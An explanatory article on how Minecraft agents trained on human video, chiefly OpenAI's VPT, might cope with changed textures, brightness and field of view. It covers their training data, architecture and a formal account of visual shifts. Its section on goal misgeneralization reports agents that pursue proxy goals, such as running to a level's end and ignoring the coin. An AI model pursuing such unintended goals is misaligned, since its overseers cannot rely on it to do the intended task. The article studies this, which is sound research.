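# How robust are Minecraft agents trained on human video to changes in the game's appearance?

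## What is a Minecraft policy trained on human video?

Minecraft is a video game, released by the studio Mojang in 2011, in which players break, carry and place cubic blocks. Each new game generates a new world. In survival mode, which most AI research uses, the player starts with nothing and must gather materials, craft tools, find food and survive the monsters that come out at night. Minecraft has become a popular testing ground for AI agents partly because it sets no score to maximise and because people have uploaded a huge amount of video of themselves playing it. Some of these agents play roughly as a person does. They receive the screen image, send key presses and mouse movements, and learned much of what they do from recordings of human players.

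Such an agent's only information about the game is how it looks on screen, which players can easily change. They can install a resource pack, a set of files that replaces the game's textures without changing its rules. They can also brighten the picture, widen the field of view (the angle of the game world that fits on the screen) or enlarge the menus. How well an agent would play after such changes depends on what it learned to respond to, and therefore on its training.

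Researchers usually measure an agent by how far it gets along the route to diamonds. The player punches a tree for logs, turns the logs into planks and sticks, builds a crafting table and makes a wooden pickaxe. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, a furnace smelts the ore into ingots, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. Three diamonds and two sticks make a diamond pickaxe. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) reports that proficient players needed a median of 50 seconds, about 970 consecutive actions, to make a crafting table, and upwards of 20 minutes, about 24,000 actions, to make a diamond pickaxe. A single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, so a program that pressed the attack button at random half the time would succeed with probability $(1/2)^{60}$, less than one in a billion billion.

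A policy is the part of an agent that chooses its actions. In the agents covered here, it is a neural network that takes the observations so far, $o_1,\dots,o_t$, and returns a probability for each possible next action, $\pi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$. The agent samples one action from these probabilities, so two runs from the same start can go differently. A pixel-based policy receives only the screen image as input. It gets no coordinates or list of nearby blocks, so to chop down a tree it has to locate the tree in the image.

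### From web video to a working policy

The simplest way to train a policy on human play is behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict what a player did from what the player saw. This requires recordings labelled with the player's actions, which gameplay videos on the web lack. OpenAI developed Video PreTraining (VPT) to address this problem, and the name refers to both the method and the family of policies it produced.

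OpenAI paid contractors to play Minecraft while a recorder saved every keypress and mouse movement alongside the video. Baker and colleagues used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model (IDM), a network that infers which keypresses and mouse movements produced a stretch of video. The IDM uses the frames both before and after an action, so if the view swings left between two frames, it can infer that the mouse moved left. A policy has a much harder task because it must predict the player's next action from the past alone, and the IDM was about a hundred times more data-efficient than behavioural cloning on the same recordings. On contractor play held out from training, the IDM predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movement. Later trials suggested that 100 hours of labelled play would have worked nearly as well.

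The team then ran the IDM over web video. Keyword searches had brought in about 270,000 hours, of which about 70,000 survived a filter for clean survival-mode footage, and the IDM supplied an inferred action for each frame. Behavioural cloning on those labels means choosing the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_{t} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action that the IDM inferred at step $t$. The sum grows whenever the network gave a low probability to what the player apparently did. Training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors and produced the VPT foundation model, with half a billion adjustable weights. Set down in a new world with no further training, it chops trees, makes planks, swims, hunts animals and climbs by jumping and placing blocks under itself. It is slow, though. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, against 5.44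 for the contractors.

That formula has no term for trees. The network learns to use trunk-like pixels only so far as they help predict that the player is about to hold down the attack button, and another pattern that predicted this equally well across 70,000 hours of video could be used instead. The training objective doesn't determine which pattern the network uses, and this accounts for much of the uncertainty about how such a policy would respond to a change of textures.

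Fine-tuning, which is further training with a narrower focus, helps the foundation model complete more of the steps needed to get diamonds. The team tried more behavioural cloning, once on about 3,000 hours of web video from the opening minutes of new games, and once on about 420 hours of recordings of contractors building a simple house. After training on the house-building recordings, the policy made 213 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model and began to make stone tools, which the foundation model never did.

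The largest gains came from reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays, collects rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* rewards the agent for collecting items, with an eighth of a point for each of the first eight logs, 4 points for an iron pickaxe, and 8/3 for every diamond. Over about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, the policy that had been trained to imitate the opening-minutes videos learned the whole sequence. An extra training term, $\rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{pt}, \pi_\theta)$, kept it close to what it had learned from people. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the new policy's action probabilities $\pi_\theta$ have moved from those of the frozen earlier policy $\pi_{pt}$, and $\rho$ is a weight that shrinks as training goes on. Without this term, the agent got no further than crafting tables, probably because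 it lost later skills before they could earn any reward. A network that started from random weights earned almost nothing and never learned to collect logs reliably. The agent therefore needed the human video to get started, even though it went on to practise for far longer than any person has played.

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) later examined the finished agent's internals. It reported that the agent gets an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes, a diamond in 20% and a diamond pickaxe in 2%. OpenAI put the last figure at 2.5%. Human players with the same objective got the three items in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes. In 2022, VPT was the first program to craft diamond tools. Its success rates are now of historical interest, but VPT still matters because OpenAI released its weights, so outsiders can put it in unusual situations and observe what it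 does.

### What goes in and what comes out

The game draws each frame for VPT at 640×360 pixels, with a field of view of 70 degrees (Minecraft's default), the interface at size 2, and brightness at 2, a common setting in online videos. Software then shrinks the frame to 128×128, which discards about 93% of the pixels and squashes the wide picture into a square by reducing its width by a factor of 5 and its height by a factor of 2.8. This size was chosen to save computation, as the smallest found at which a person could still make out the menus. The shrunken image keeps what a player would have on screen, including the row of hearts, the swinging arm, the hotbar (the strip of items ready for use) and, when a menu is open, the mouse cursor. The software around the game also records the exact contents of the inventory, but the policy never receives this record.

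The policy can draw on the last 128 frames, which is 6.4 seconds of memory at 20 frames a second. The task takes it between 3 and 10 minutes when it succeeds. Any information it uses about its progress must therefore be visible in the last few seconds of small, blurry frames. Jucys and colleagues found that the network gives the most weight to the latest three or four frames and to some scattered older ones, such as the moment a block broke or a notice popped up after the agent made a stone pickaxe. They speculate that the older frames mark which stage of the task the agent has reached.

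A convolutional network called a ResNet first processes each frame separately. Its small learned filters pass over the image and respond to local patterns, and three successive blocks each halve the width and height, reducing 128×128 pixels to a 16×16 grid of features. Two more layers condense the grid into a single list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the half-billion-weight model. A transformer, the design also used in language models, then combines the list for each frame with information from earlier frames through four layers of attention. The final layers convert the result into action probabilities. The agent trained with reinforcement learning uses a version about half the size. All these parts were trained together to predict actions, and the ResNet was not separately trained to recognize objects such as trees or cows.

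Twenty times a second the policy returns an action, which consists of keys and a mouse movement. There are 20 on/off inputs: walking in four directions, jumping, sneaking, sprinting, attacking, using an item, dropping one, opening the inventory, and the nine hotbar slots. The mouse moves along two axes, and on each axis the policy picks one of 11 bins, narrow for small movements and wide for large ones. Every combination of these would come to $2^{20} \times 11^2$, more than a hundred million. Many combinations are pointless, since walking forwards and backwards at once leaves the player standing still. With the useless ones gone, and with the mouse reduced to a yes-or-no choice of whether to move, the count falls to

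$$3^3 \times 10 \times 2^4 \times 2 + 1 = 8{,}641$$

The paper prints this number as 8,461, evidently with two digits swapped. If the mouse moves, a second output selects one of the $11 \times 11 = 121$ places it could go. The same mouse movement turns the player's head in the open world and slides a cursor across the screen when a menu is open. Crafting therefore requires the policy to drag items between small squares that it can locate only from the image.

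### Other uses of human video

VPT's policy imitates human video, but such video can also train a model that judges or guides a policy. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos of Minecraft, with 33 years of footage and 2.2 billion words of transcript. These were used to train MineCLIP, a network that encodes a 16-frame clip and a sentence and scores how well they match. An agent can then be given an instruction and rewarded according to how closely the clip of its behaviour matches the words. In the paper's tests, this reward worked better than a hand-written one for hunting cows (83.5% success against 48.3%) but much worse for shearing sheep (12.1% against 52.3%). An agent that learns from such a reward doesn't need to copy human key presses. If the textures changed during its training, however, the scores might become inaccurate, and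 the agent would then learn from a faulty reward.

*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) combines the two uses in a version of VPT that follows instructions, which the original cannot do. The agent passes a goal, given as a MineCLIP encoding $z$, through a learned linear map and adds the result to the output of VPT's image stage, so that $x_t$ becomes $x_t + Wz + b$. To make the training data, Lifshitz and colleagues picked a later moment in each stretch of recorded play and treated its MineCLIP encoding as the player's goal from the start. Behavioural cloning on the relabelled recordings taught the policy which actions lead to which sights. A second, small network turns a written instruction into an encoding like one from a clip of the finished task. The fine-tuning cost about $60 of computing, and the agent reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks.

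Human video thus enters STEVE-1 through both VPT and MineCLIP, and a change in appearance could cause problems in two places. The policy might misinterpret the live image. Separately, the goal that the small network produces from text would still encode the task as it looks in ordinary Minecraft, so the agent would be working toward a sight that no longer appears in the altered game. This second problem is a guess based on the design.

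*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) uses recorded play to train a world model, a network that takes the frames so far and an action and predicts what the screen will show next. The paper's agent, Dreamer 4, first learns to clone actions from the recordings, then improves by reinforcement learning inside the predicted game, without interacting with the real one. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recorded data alone. Its policy works on a short code for each frame instead of raw pixels. A separate network, the tokenizer, produces this code, having learned to compress frames of recorded play and rebuild them. Unfamiliar textures could cause problems at this stage if the code failed to preserve what the policy needs.

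### Minecraft agents in late 2026

Newer policies that play from the screen do much better than VPT on short tasks. HiSTEVE, the agent in *HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), replaces VPT's network with a seven-billion-weight model already trained on images and text. It scores 85% on a set of mining, fighting, crafting and smelting tasks where VPT averages 10%. HiSTEVE keeps VPT's style of actions at 20 steps a second, and the policy in *Attacca* (2026) also uses VPT's mouse and keyboard controls.

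Diamonds remain hard for agents that play this way. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Mirror, a system in which a video model generates the next few frames of skilled play and an inverse dynamics model infers the keys that would produce them. Trained only on recordings, Mirror got a diamond in 5.5% of hour-long episodes, compared with 0.7% for Dreamer 4. A variant that learned which keys to press by trying them in the game, without action labels or rewards, made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of episodes. Neither of Mirror's figures is comparable with VPT's 20% for diamonds, which VPT reached after about 230,000 hours of practice with rewards.

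AI agents have beaten Minecraft without reading the screen. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of Google's model one instruction, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The team did it in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. Each agent writes short programs for Mineflayer, a software library that controls a Minecraft character, and gets back text describing its position, its health, what it is carrying and which blocks are around it. Mineflayer identifies each block by type, even behind solid rock. Because the agents get text instead of images, a resource pack would make no difference to them. The pictures in the report show the team's world in an open-source texture pack instead of Minecraft's textures. The researchers note that playing from pixels with keyboard and mouse remains much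 harder.

*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the structured description helps by running the same language-model agents in the same worlds under two conditions. When the agents' tools could read every block the game had loaded nearby, three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs. When the tools could use only what the character had seen or touched, the same models reached one in 32% to 40% of runs. Even the stricter condition reports the true type of each visible block, whatever the lighting, so the drop reflects the difficulty of searching and does not measure how well the agents recognise blocks by their appearance.

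## What makes a change visual, rather than a change of rules or goals?

The language-model agents in *EviCraft* read block types from the game's own records, while VPT receives only a picture made from those records. A visual change can therefore be defined as one that alters the picture but not the records.

The state $s$ of a Minecraft world is everything the game stores about it at a given moment, including the type of every block, the position and health of every creature, the contents of the inventory, and the time of day. A drawing function $f$ turns the state into an image, $o = f(s)$, and a pixel-based policy receives only $o$. When the policy returns an action $a$, the rules of the game determine the probability of each next state $s'$, written $T(s' \mid s, a)$. The task adds a reward $R(s, a)$, for instance for collecting a diamond. Neither $T$ nor $R$ depends on the image, so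 diamond ore that a resource pack paints green still takes an iron pickaxe to mine and still yields a diamond.

A visual shift replaces $f$ with another drawing function $f'$ and leaves $T$ and $R$ unchanged. A rule shift changes $T$. For example, in late 2021 Mojang changed the rules so that monsters spawn only in complete darkness. A cave dimly lit by torches could look the same as before but be much safer. A goal-relevant shift separates the intended goal from a cue that coincided with it in training. Whether a change is goal-relevant therefore depends on what the training contained as well as on the change itself, and a change can be both visual and goal-relevant.

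### The standard classification

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe such changes with a contextual Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of the states, actions, rules and rewards described above, with the next state depending only on the current state and action. The contextual version adds a variable $c$, the context, which stays fixed for a whole episode and selects one version of the game, such as a level's random seed, a colour scheme or a camera angle. The image becomes $f(s, c)$, and the rules, the reward and the starting state can depend on $c$ too. A zero-shot test takes a policy trained on one set of contexts and measures its average reward on another, with no further training. The policy may still adapt within an episode by using what it has seen so far.

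In this scheme, a context can vary the starting state, the rules, the observation and the reward. In Kirk and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, a different location changes the starting state, a different road surface changes the rules, weather and lighting change the observation, and a different destination changes the reward. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) uses the same four categories and counts a change as observational only if the underlying state stays the same. Other work calls $f$ a rendering function, and *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) gives the view from a particular camera angle as an example.

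A resource pack changes what the agent observes, and benchmarks rarely vary that alone. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 29 vary the observation, but only 10 of those vary nothing else. They list Malmo, a research platform built on Minecraft, as varying the starting state and reward, but not the appearance.

Minecraft papers can also use "zero-shot generalization" to mean handling new tasks rather than new appearances. Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, define the context as the object named in the instruction, so an agent that has learned to hunt cows and sheep might have to hunt a horse. On unseen hunting targets, their agent's success rate was around 300% higher than that of agents conditioned on the words alone. That is a good result, but the test didn't change how any animal looks.

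Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to the resource-pack case. They hold one game fixed and vary only the drawing. With the letters changed to fit the notation here, their drawing function is

$$f_\theta(s) = h\big(u(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big),$$

where $u$ draws what stays the same in every version, such as characters and monsters, $g_\theta$ draws what differs between versions, such as backgrounds, and $h$ combines them into one image. A policy that ignored $g_\theta$ would earn the same reward in every version.

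Their motivating example is an agent trained on *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the clock and scoreboard change as the player progresses. A map of which pixels influenced the agent highlighted the scoreboard, and an agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the target score on the training levels. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average score on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design, and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another.

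Song and colleagues count textures among the features a policy should ignore. This suits the clouds in Sonic but is a poor fit for Minecraft, where most blocks are cubes of the same size and stone differs from iron ore mainly in texture. A policy has to use textures to play Minecraft, so being robust to a resource pack can't mean ignoring them.

### What a policy could recover in principle

Some visual shifts keep all the information that the old picture contained. Formally, there is a function $g$ that turns each new image back into the old one, so that $g(f'(s)) = f(s)$ for every state. A pack that gives each type of block its own new colour comes close to this. Given $g$, anyone could repair the old policy $\pi$ by converting each image before passing it on:

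$$\pi'(a_t \mid o'_1,\dots,o'_t) = \pi\big(a_t \mid g(o'_1),\dots,g(o'_t)\big).$$

The repaired policy plays exactly as well as the original did, so a good policy for the new pack exists. The trained network isn't that policy, because it has no access to $g$. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this can matter, using an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a particular order in a 3D world full of obstacles. When the researchers flipped its observations vertically, which a line of code could undo, the agent got stuck near the top of the map.

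Theory also gives no general guarantee that an agent will generalize to a new appearance. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) considers families of environments that differ only in the drawing function, and notes that generalizing to a new member can be impossible unless the drawing functions share some structure. For a resource pack, that structure might be the shapes of trees and animals, or where blocks tend to occur.

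The ideal case is called a block Markov decision process, which *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019) introduced. In it, each observation can come from only one state. (The "blocks" are groups of images, not Minecraft's cubes.) An agent can then learn a decoder from images to states and plan over the states, which are far fewer, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Such an agent would need only a new decoder to handle a new resource pack. VPT isn't divided this way, because OpenAI trained its image stage and action stage together.

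Even with its ordinary textures, Minecraft doesn't show everything about the game's state on screen. The screen never shows what lies behind a wall, and infested blocks look just like stone but release insects called silverfish when they break. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a change hides anything that the old picture showed.

A pack that draws two different blocks alike does lose something, and so does a blur. Let $J(\pi, f)$ be the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns when $f$ draws the game, and let $g$ now stand for the blurring or merging. Then

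$$\max_\pi J(\pi,\, g \circ f) \;\le\; \max_\pi J(\pi,\, f),$$

because an agent with the clear picture could always blur it and copy whatever the best agent with the blurred picture does. This is a case of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. As *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) puts it, garbling an observation can leave the best expected outcome unchanged or lower it, but can't raise it.

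Suppose a tunnel ends half the time in water, which the agent can swim through for a reward of 1, and half the time in lava, which kills it for a reward of −1. Turning back gives a reward of 0. An agent that can tell the two apart swims through the water and turns back from the lava, for an average reward of $\tfrac12$. If a texture pack makes them look the same, going ahead averages $\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(-1) = 0$, the same as turning back. Training on that pack can't recover the lost $\tfrac12$ unless something else distinguishes lava from water. The loss depends on the task, though. A pack that makes granite and diorite look the same doesn't hurt an agent looking for diamonds, because neither block helps it get them.

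Roboticists have long faced the same problem, which they call perceptual aliasing. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent leaves an office to reach a printer and ends up in one of two places that look like the same hall but require different actions. Any fixed rule that chooses an action from the current view alone takes infinitely many steps on average to reach the printer. Memory can help, because a policy with access to its history can sometimes infer facts that no single observation contains, as Irpan and Song (2019) point out in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*. A Minecraft player can recognize an infested block this way, since it breaks much faster than the stone it resembles. VPT's 6.4 seconds of memory would be long enough to include that clue, but not one from a minute ago.

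For a policy, $f$ covers everything between the game's records and the network's input. For VPT, that includes shrinking the frame to 128×128 pixels. Fine detail lost in the shrinking makes no difference to VPT, so two textures that a person easily tells apart at full size might become indistinguishable in the small image.

### Hard cases

**Brightness and night.** The brightness setting changes only $f$. It doesn't alter the light values that Minecraft stores for each block and uses to determine where monsters can appear. Nightfall also darkens the screen, but it does so by changing the state, while $f$ stays the same. According to the Minecraft Wiki, night lasts about seven minutes, moonlight provides a light level of only 4, and zombies, skeletons and other hostile creatures appear. An agent that does badly at night may have failed to make out the trees, or a skeleton it could see clearly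 may have shot it. Lowering the brightness at noon would isolate the visual effect of darkness. The tests of weather and terrain that researchers have run on Minecraft agents also mix visual effects with other effects of changing the state.

Moving the agent from a forest biome to a desert is a change of starting state, even though it changes nearly every pixel. The desert has hardly any trees, so an agent that never makes a crafting table there may have no wood.

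**Field of view.** This setting, which runs from 30 to 110 degrees according to the Minecraft Wiki, changes only $f$. A wider view shows trees and monsters that were off the edge of the screen, but the number of pixels stays the same, so each block in the middle gets fewer. Neither picture can be worked out from the other, and Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank them. A wider view might help an agent find a forest but make it less likely to recognize ore.

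Enlarging the game's menus is mainly a visual change, but it also slightly changes the rules for an agent that works the menus with a mouse cursor. The inventory slots move further apart, so a mouse movement that used to carry an item to the next slot now falls short. This counts as a rule change because the same action in the same situation has a different result.

Suppose a texture pack draws stone as diamond ore and diamond ore as stone. This changes only $f$, and someone who knew about the swap could undo it. But a policy that digs towards pale blue specks would now dig stone and walk past diamonds. The swap is a visual shift and also a goal-relevant one, since it separates diamonds from the look they had in training.

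The swap is also a slightly unfair test. Irpan and Song argue that a benchmark should allow a single policy to be optimal in every version of the game used for training or testing. Random new textures usually meet this condition, because the best action stays the same and the new picture doesn't already mean something else. The swap does not, at least for a single block seen close up, because the best response to the same image is to dig under the ordinary pack and to move on under the swapped one. A person would probably notice the swap after seeing a whole cave wall of apparent diamond, or after mining some and getting cobblestone. A policy could do the same only if its training had taught it to use such evidence.

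Even with ordinary textures, VPT's choice of target isn't obvious. Jucys and colleagues gave it an iron pickaxe and put it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. It chose the tree in the first run and the ore in the second, although mining the ore earned 20 times the reward. A handful of runs with swapped textures would therefore reveal little about what the agent was trying to get.

### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

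Knowing what changed in the game isn't enough to predict how an agent will fail. It may stop acting competently under the new conditions, which is a capability failure, or it may stay competent but pursue something other than the intended goal, which is goal misgeneralization.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the latter with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so getting the coin and going right earned identical rewards. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

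Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's recorded behaviour $\tau$. Under the first, the agent is maximising some reward, and $\tau$ has probability $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$. Under the second, the agent is a device, a policy with no such aim, and $\tau$ has probability $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. They calculated these probabilities only for a small grid world. For CoinRun, they proposed a plausible alternative goal and tested it against a rival explanation, that the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level.

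Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of the intended task under the new conditions, meaning that a little further tuning would get it there much faster than learning from scratch. Their example uses the same sphere-visiting agent that got stuck when they flipped its observations. In training, it had often shared the world with an expert that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It navigated well but was penalized repeatedly, and it scored far worse than random movement would have. It could observe its own rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop.

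Both of these cases of goal misgeneralization came from changes to the world, not to its appearance. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to a visual change. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, excluding those where the line blocked the way, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. If the intended goal was the line, the agent usually failed to pursue it after the colour changed, although the test also added a new object in the line's old colour.

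Either kind of change can produce either kind of failure:

| What changed | Capability failure | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| Only the drawing | Flipped observations leave the sphere-visiting agent stuck (Shah and colleagues) | Swapped textures lead a policy to mine stone skilfully in place of diamonds (hypothetical) |
| The state or the rules | An agent that memorised moves for a few levels flounders in new ones (Langosco and colleagues, on earlier work) | The coin moves, and the agent runs to the end of the level (Langosco and colleagues) |

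The two definitions can conflict when a visual change destroys information. Suppose a texture pack makes stone and diamond ore look identical, and the agent tunnels steadily through stone. It gets little reward but its behaviour looks purposeful, so this could be goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. But if nothing else on screen reveals the ore, tuning can't teach the agent to seek it out, so under Shah and colleagues' definition this is a capability failure. If the pack swapped the two textures instead, a little tuning would probably fix the behaviour, and it would be goal misgeneralization under both definitions. Real cases can be harder to classify, such as when VPT attacked a villager after apparently mistaking it for a tree.

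## How much visual variety did training contain, and what did the gaps do?

Whether VPT would cope with an unfamiliar texture pack depends partly on how many different looks its training videos contained. OpenAI tried to keep that number low. According to *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, the team preferred single-player footage of version 1.16, played on a computer, with the default look and no modifications that make Minecraft look realistic. The policy was going to play in an unmodified game, and the team wanted the videos to match that game as closely as possible.

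### How OpenAI chose the videos

OpenAI found its videos with search phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and "minecraft gameplay no webcam". If a video came with a title and description, the team rejected it if either contained any of 15 terms. Most of the terms refer to game consoles, phones or other ways of playing, such as "ps4", "pocket edition" and "skyblock". Only "realistic minecraft" is plainly about appearance, although "how to install" and "how to download" probably caught some videos promoting texture packs. The list doesn't include "shaders", "texture pack" or "resource pack", and adding them would still have missed the many players who use a pack without mentioning it in the title.

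A classifier then cut the remaining 270,000 hours of video to about 70,000. To train it, OpenAI paid five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to sort 8,800 video frames into three groups. Clean frames showed only survival mode. The second group showed survival mode with an overlay, such as a channel logo, a subscribe button or a picture of the narrator. The third held everything else, including other games and Minecraft's creative mode, where players have unlimited materials. OpenAI told workers to recognise survival mode by the row of hearts, the row of drumsticks that shows hunger, and the bar of held items.

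CLIP, an OpenAI network that encodes images, turned each labelled frame into a list of 1,024 numbers. OpenAI trained a support vector machine, a standard classification method, on these lists to separate the clean frames from the rest. It then ran the classifier on three frames per second of video, kept videos in which at least 80% of frames were classified as clean, and extracted the clean stretches that lasted five seconds or more.

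A frame drawn with a resource pack counts as clean under these instructions, as long as the hearts, drumsticks and item bar are visible and no logo covers the picture. The same goes for frames drawn with shaders, add-ons that change how the game draws light, shadow and water, so the workers had no reason to reject either. The classifier may still have removed some of this footage by accident, because CLIP's numbers also reflect an image's general style, and a world drawn with heavy shaders might resemble other games more than ordinary Minecraft.

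The training videos contained some visual variety, but nobody has reported how much. The conference version of *Video PreTraining (VPT)* describes the web data as "fairly noisy and varied" because players choose their own graphics settings. Some of the variety probably came from changes to the game itself, since Mojang redrew the default textures in 2019 and the searches for videos didn't exclude older ones.

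If 1% of the footage showed packs and shaders, VPT would have trained on 700 hours of them, more than the 420 hours of house-building that changed its behaviour so much. It's unclear whether that would be enough for it to handle them reliably. In OpenAI's trials with smaller amounts of data, the policy began making crafting tables only after training on more than 5,000 hours of video. But a policy that has already learned to craft from ordinary footage may need far fewer examples to craft under another pack. Moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to help the CoinRun agent, though it learned from rewards, not recordings.

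OpenAI filtered the data for simplicity and to save computation, but didn't think the filtering was strictly necessary. The team expected that a large enough policy, trained for long enough on clean and unclean video together, would still play well in an ordinary game.

### The settings OpenAI fixed

Unlike the players in web videos, OpenAI's contractors couldn't choose their own graphics settings. According to the notes that accompany OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* code, the team disabled the options screen so that contractors couldn't change the brightness or the way the game was drawn. Players normally select resource packs from the same screen. OpenAI also tested its policies in a game with fixed settings, which were almost the same as the contractors'.

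| | Web videos | Contractor recordings | Test game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Training the policy | Training the IDM; fine-tuning on house-building | Measuring play; practice with rewards |
| Brightness | Player's choice | 0 | 2 |
| Field of view | Player's choice | 70° | 70° |
| Interface size | Player's choice | 2 | 2 |
| Textures | Probably default in most videos | Default | Default |

Brightness is the exception, because OpenAI gave the contractors the game's "gloomy" setting, which it describes as the default, but set the test game's brightness to match online videos. A copy of the Minecraft Wiki at wiki.ronlab.site gives the valid range as 0 to 1 and the current default as 0.5. If OpenAI's numbers are on the same scale, the test game was brighter than the game's menu allows.

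Despite the mismatch, fine-tuning VPT on the gloomy house-building recordings greatly improved its crafting in the bright test game. This is a weak test of tolerance to brightness changes, because the brightness setting mostly affects dark places and the contractors had 10 to 15 minutes to build their houses, which is about one Minecraft daytime and a little of the night.

OpenAI also kept the item bar, the health display and the moving hand in its test game, although MineRL, the research platform it built on, removes them from the image. MineDojo draws the hand and the display too, and its developers say this is to reduce the gap between their simulator and YouTube videos.

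### Artificial variety

Researchers can add variety to recordings by altering the images at random during training, which is called data augmentation. The network still has to predict the same action from the altered picture, so it has less reason to rely on exact colours or positions. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* gives these ranges for the IDM:

| Alteration | Range |
|---|---|
| Hue | −0.2 to 0.2 |
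| Saturation, brightness and contrast | 0.8 to 1.2 times the original |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° |
| Shear (slanting the image) | −2° to 2° |
| Scale | 0.98 to 1.02 times the original |
| Shift, horizontal and vertical | −2 to 2 pixels |

The software picks one random value for each alteration and applies it to all 128 frames of a segment, so the picture doesn't flicker.

In PyTorch, the software library that OpenAI used, a hue shift of 0.5 moves a colour halfway round the colour wheel. A shift of 0.2 therefore moves it by 72 degrees, enough to turn green leaves amber or cyan. Grey stone hardly changes, because grey has no hue to shift.

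The other ranges are narrow. Multiplying brightness by 0.8 to 1.2 changes a dark pixel with a value of 10 out of 255 to between 8 and 12, so a dark cave stays dark. The game's own brightness setting would lighten the cave much more than it would a sunny field. A 2% change in scale is also far smaller than the change players can make with the field-of-view setting.

None of these alterations gives one type of block a new texture without changing the others. At most, they prepare a network for a world with a uniform tint, whereas a resource pack can make stone smoother, dirt redder and tree trunks striped in the same image.

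The policy may not have had even this much preparation. The paper describes its training as "similar to the IDM training" except for the source of the labels, which implies that OpenAI used the same augmentation. But the paper's list of settings for the policy covers only the learning rate, weight decay, epochs and batch size. OpenAI's released fine-tuning code can't settle the question, because OpenAI describes it in the accompanying notes as a rough demonstration, not an exact recreation of the original training.

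### Labels for videos that look different

The policy probably did train on some footage with unusual textures, but it could learn the right actions from that footage only if the IDM had labeled them correctly. The IDM was trained only on contractor recordings, which all used the same textures, brightness setting and field of view.

Part of the IDM's job shouldn't depend much on textures. If the whole scene slides to the right, for example, the player has turned left, whatever the textures look like. The IDM's first layer combines each pixel with the same pixel in the two frames before and the two frames after. OpenAI found this layer extremely important, which suggests the network relies largely on movement.

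Other clues are easier to disrupt. A swinging arm and spreading cracks show that the player is attacking a block, and a resource pack can redraw the cracks and the tool the player is holding. Many shaders make leaves and water sway, which adds movement that wasn't in the contractor recordings. In a video with a wider field of view, the same turn of the head moves the centre of the scene by fewer pixels, so the IDM would probably infer too small a mouse movement.

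Behavioural cloning would pass these mistakes on to the policy. Let $a$ be the player's true action, $\hat a$ the label that the IDM gives it, and $q(\hat a \mid a, o)$ the probability of that label when the player takes action $a$ in video $o$. A policy that imitated the labels perfectly would choose its actions with probabilities

$$\pi(\hat a \mid o) = \sum_a q(\hat a \mid a, o)\, p(a \mid o),$$

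where $p(a \mid o)$ describes what players really do. Everything here depends on $o$, which includes the look of the game. Suppose the IDM labelled half of all jumps as walking in videos with a particular pack. A perfect imitator would then jump half as often as people do in worlds drawn with that pack, and normally everywhere else. Adding more videos with the same pack would only teach it the error more thoroughly.

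Missed key presses could also remove footage from the training data. People do nothing in 35% of frames, but early policies trained on such frames were often idle more than 95% of the time, so OpenAI deleted frames labelled "no action". If the IDM failed to detect that a player was chopping a tree, and the mouse was still, those frames would have been deleted.

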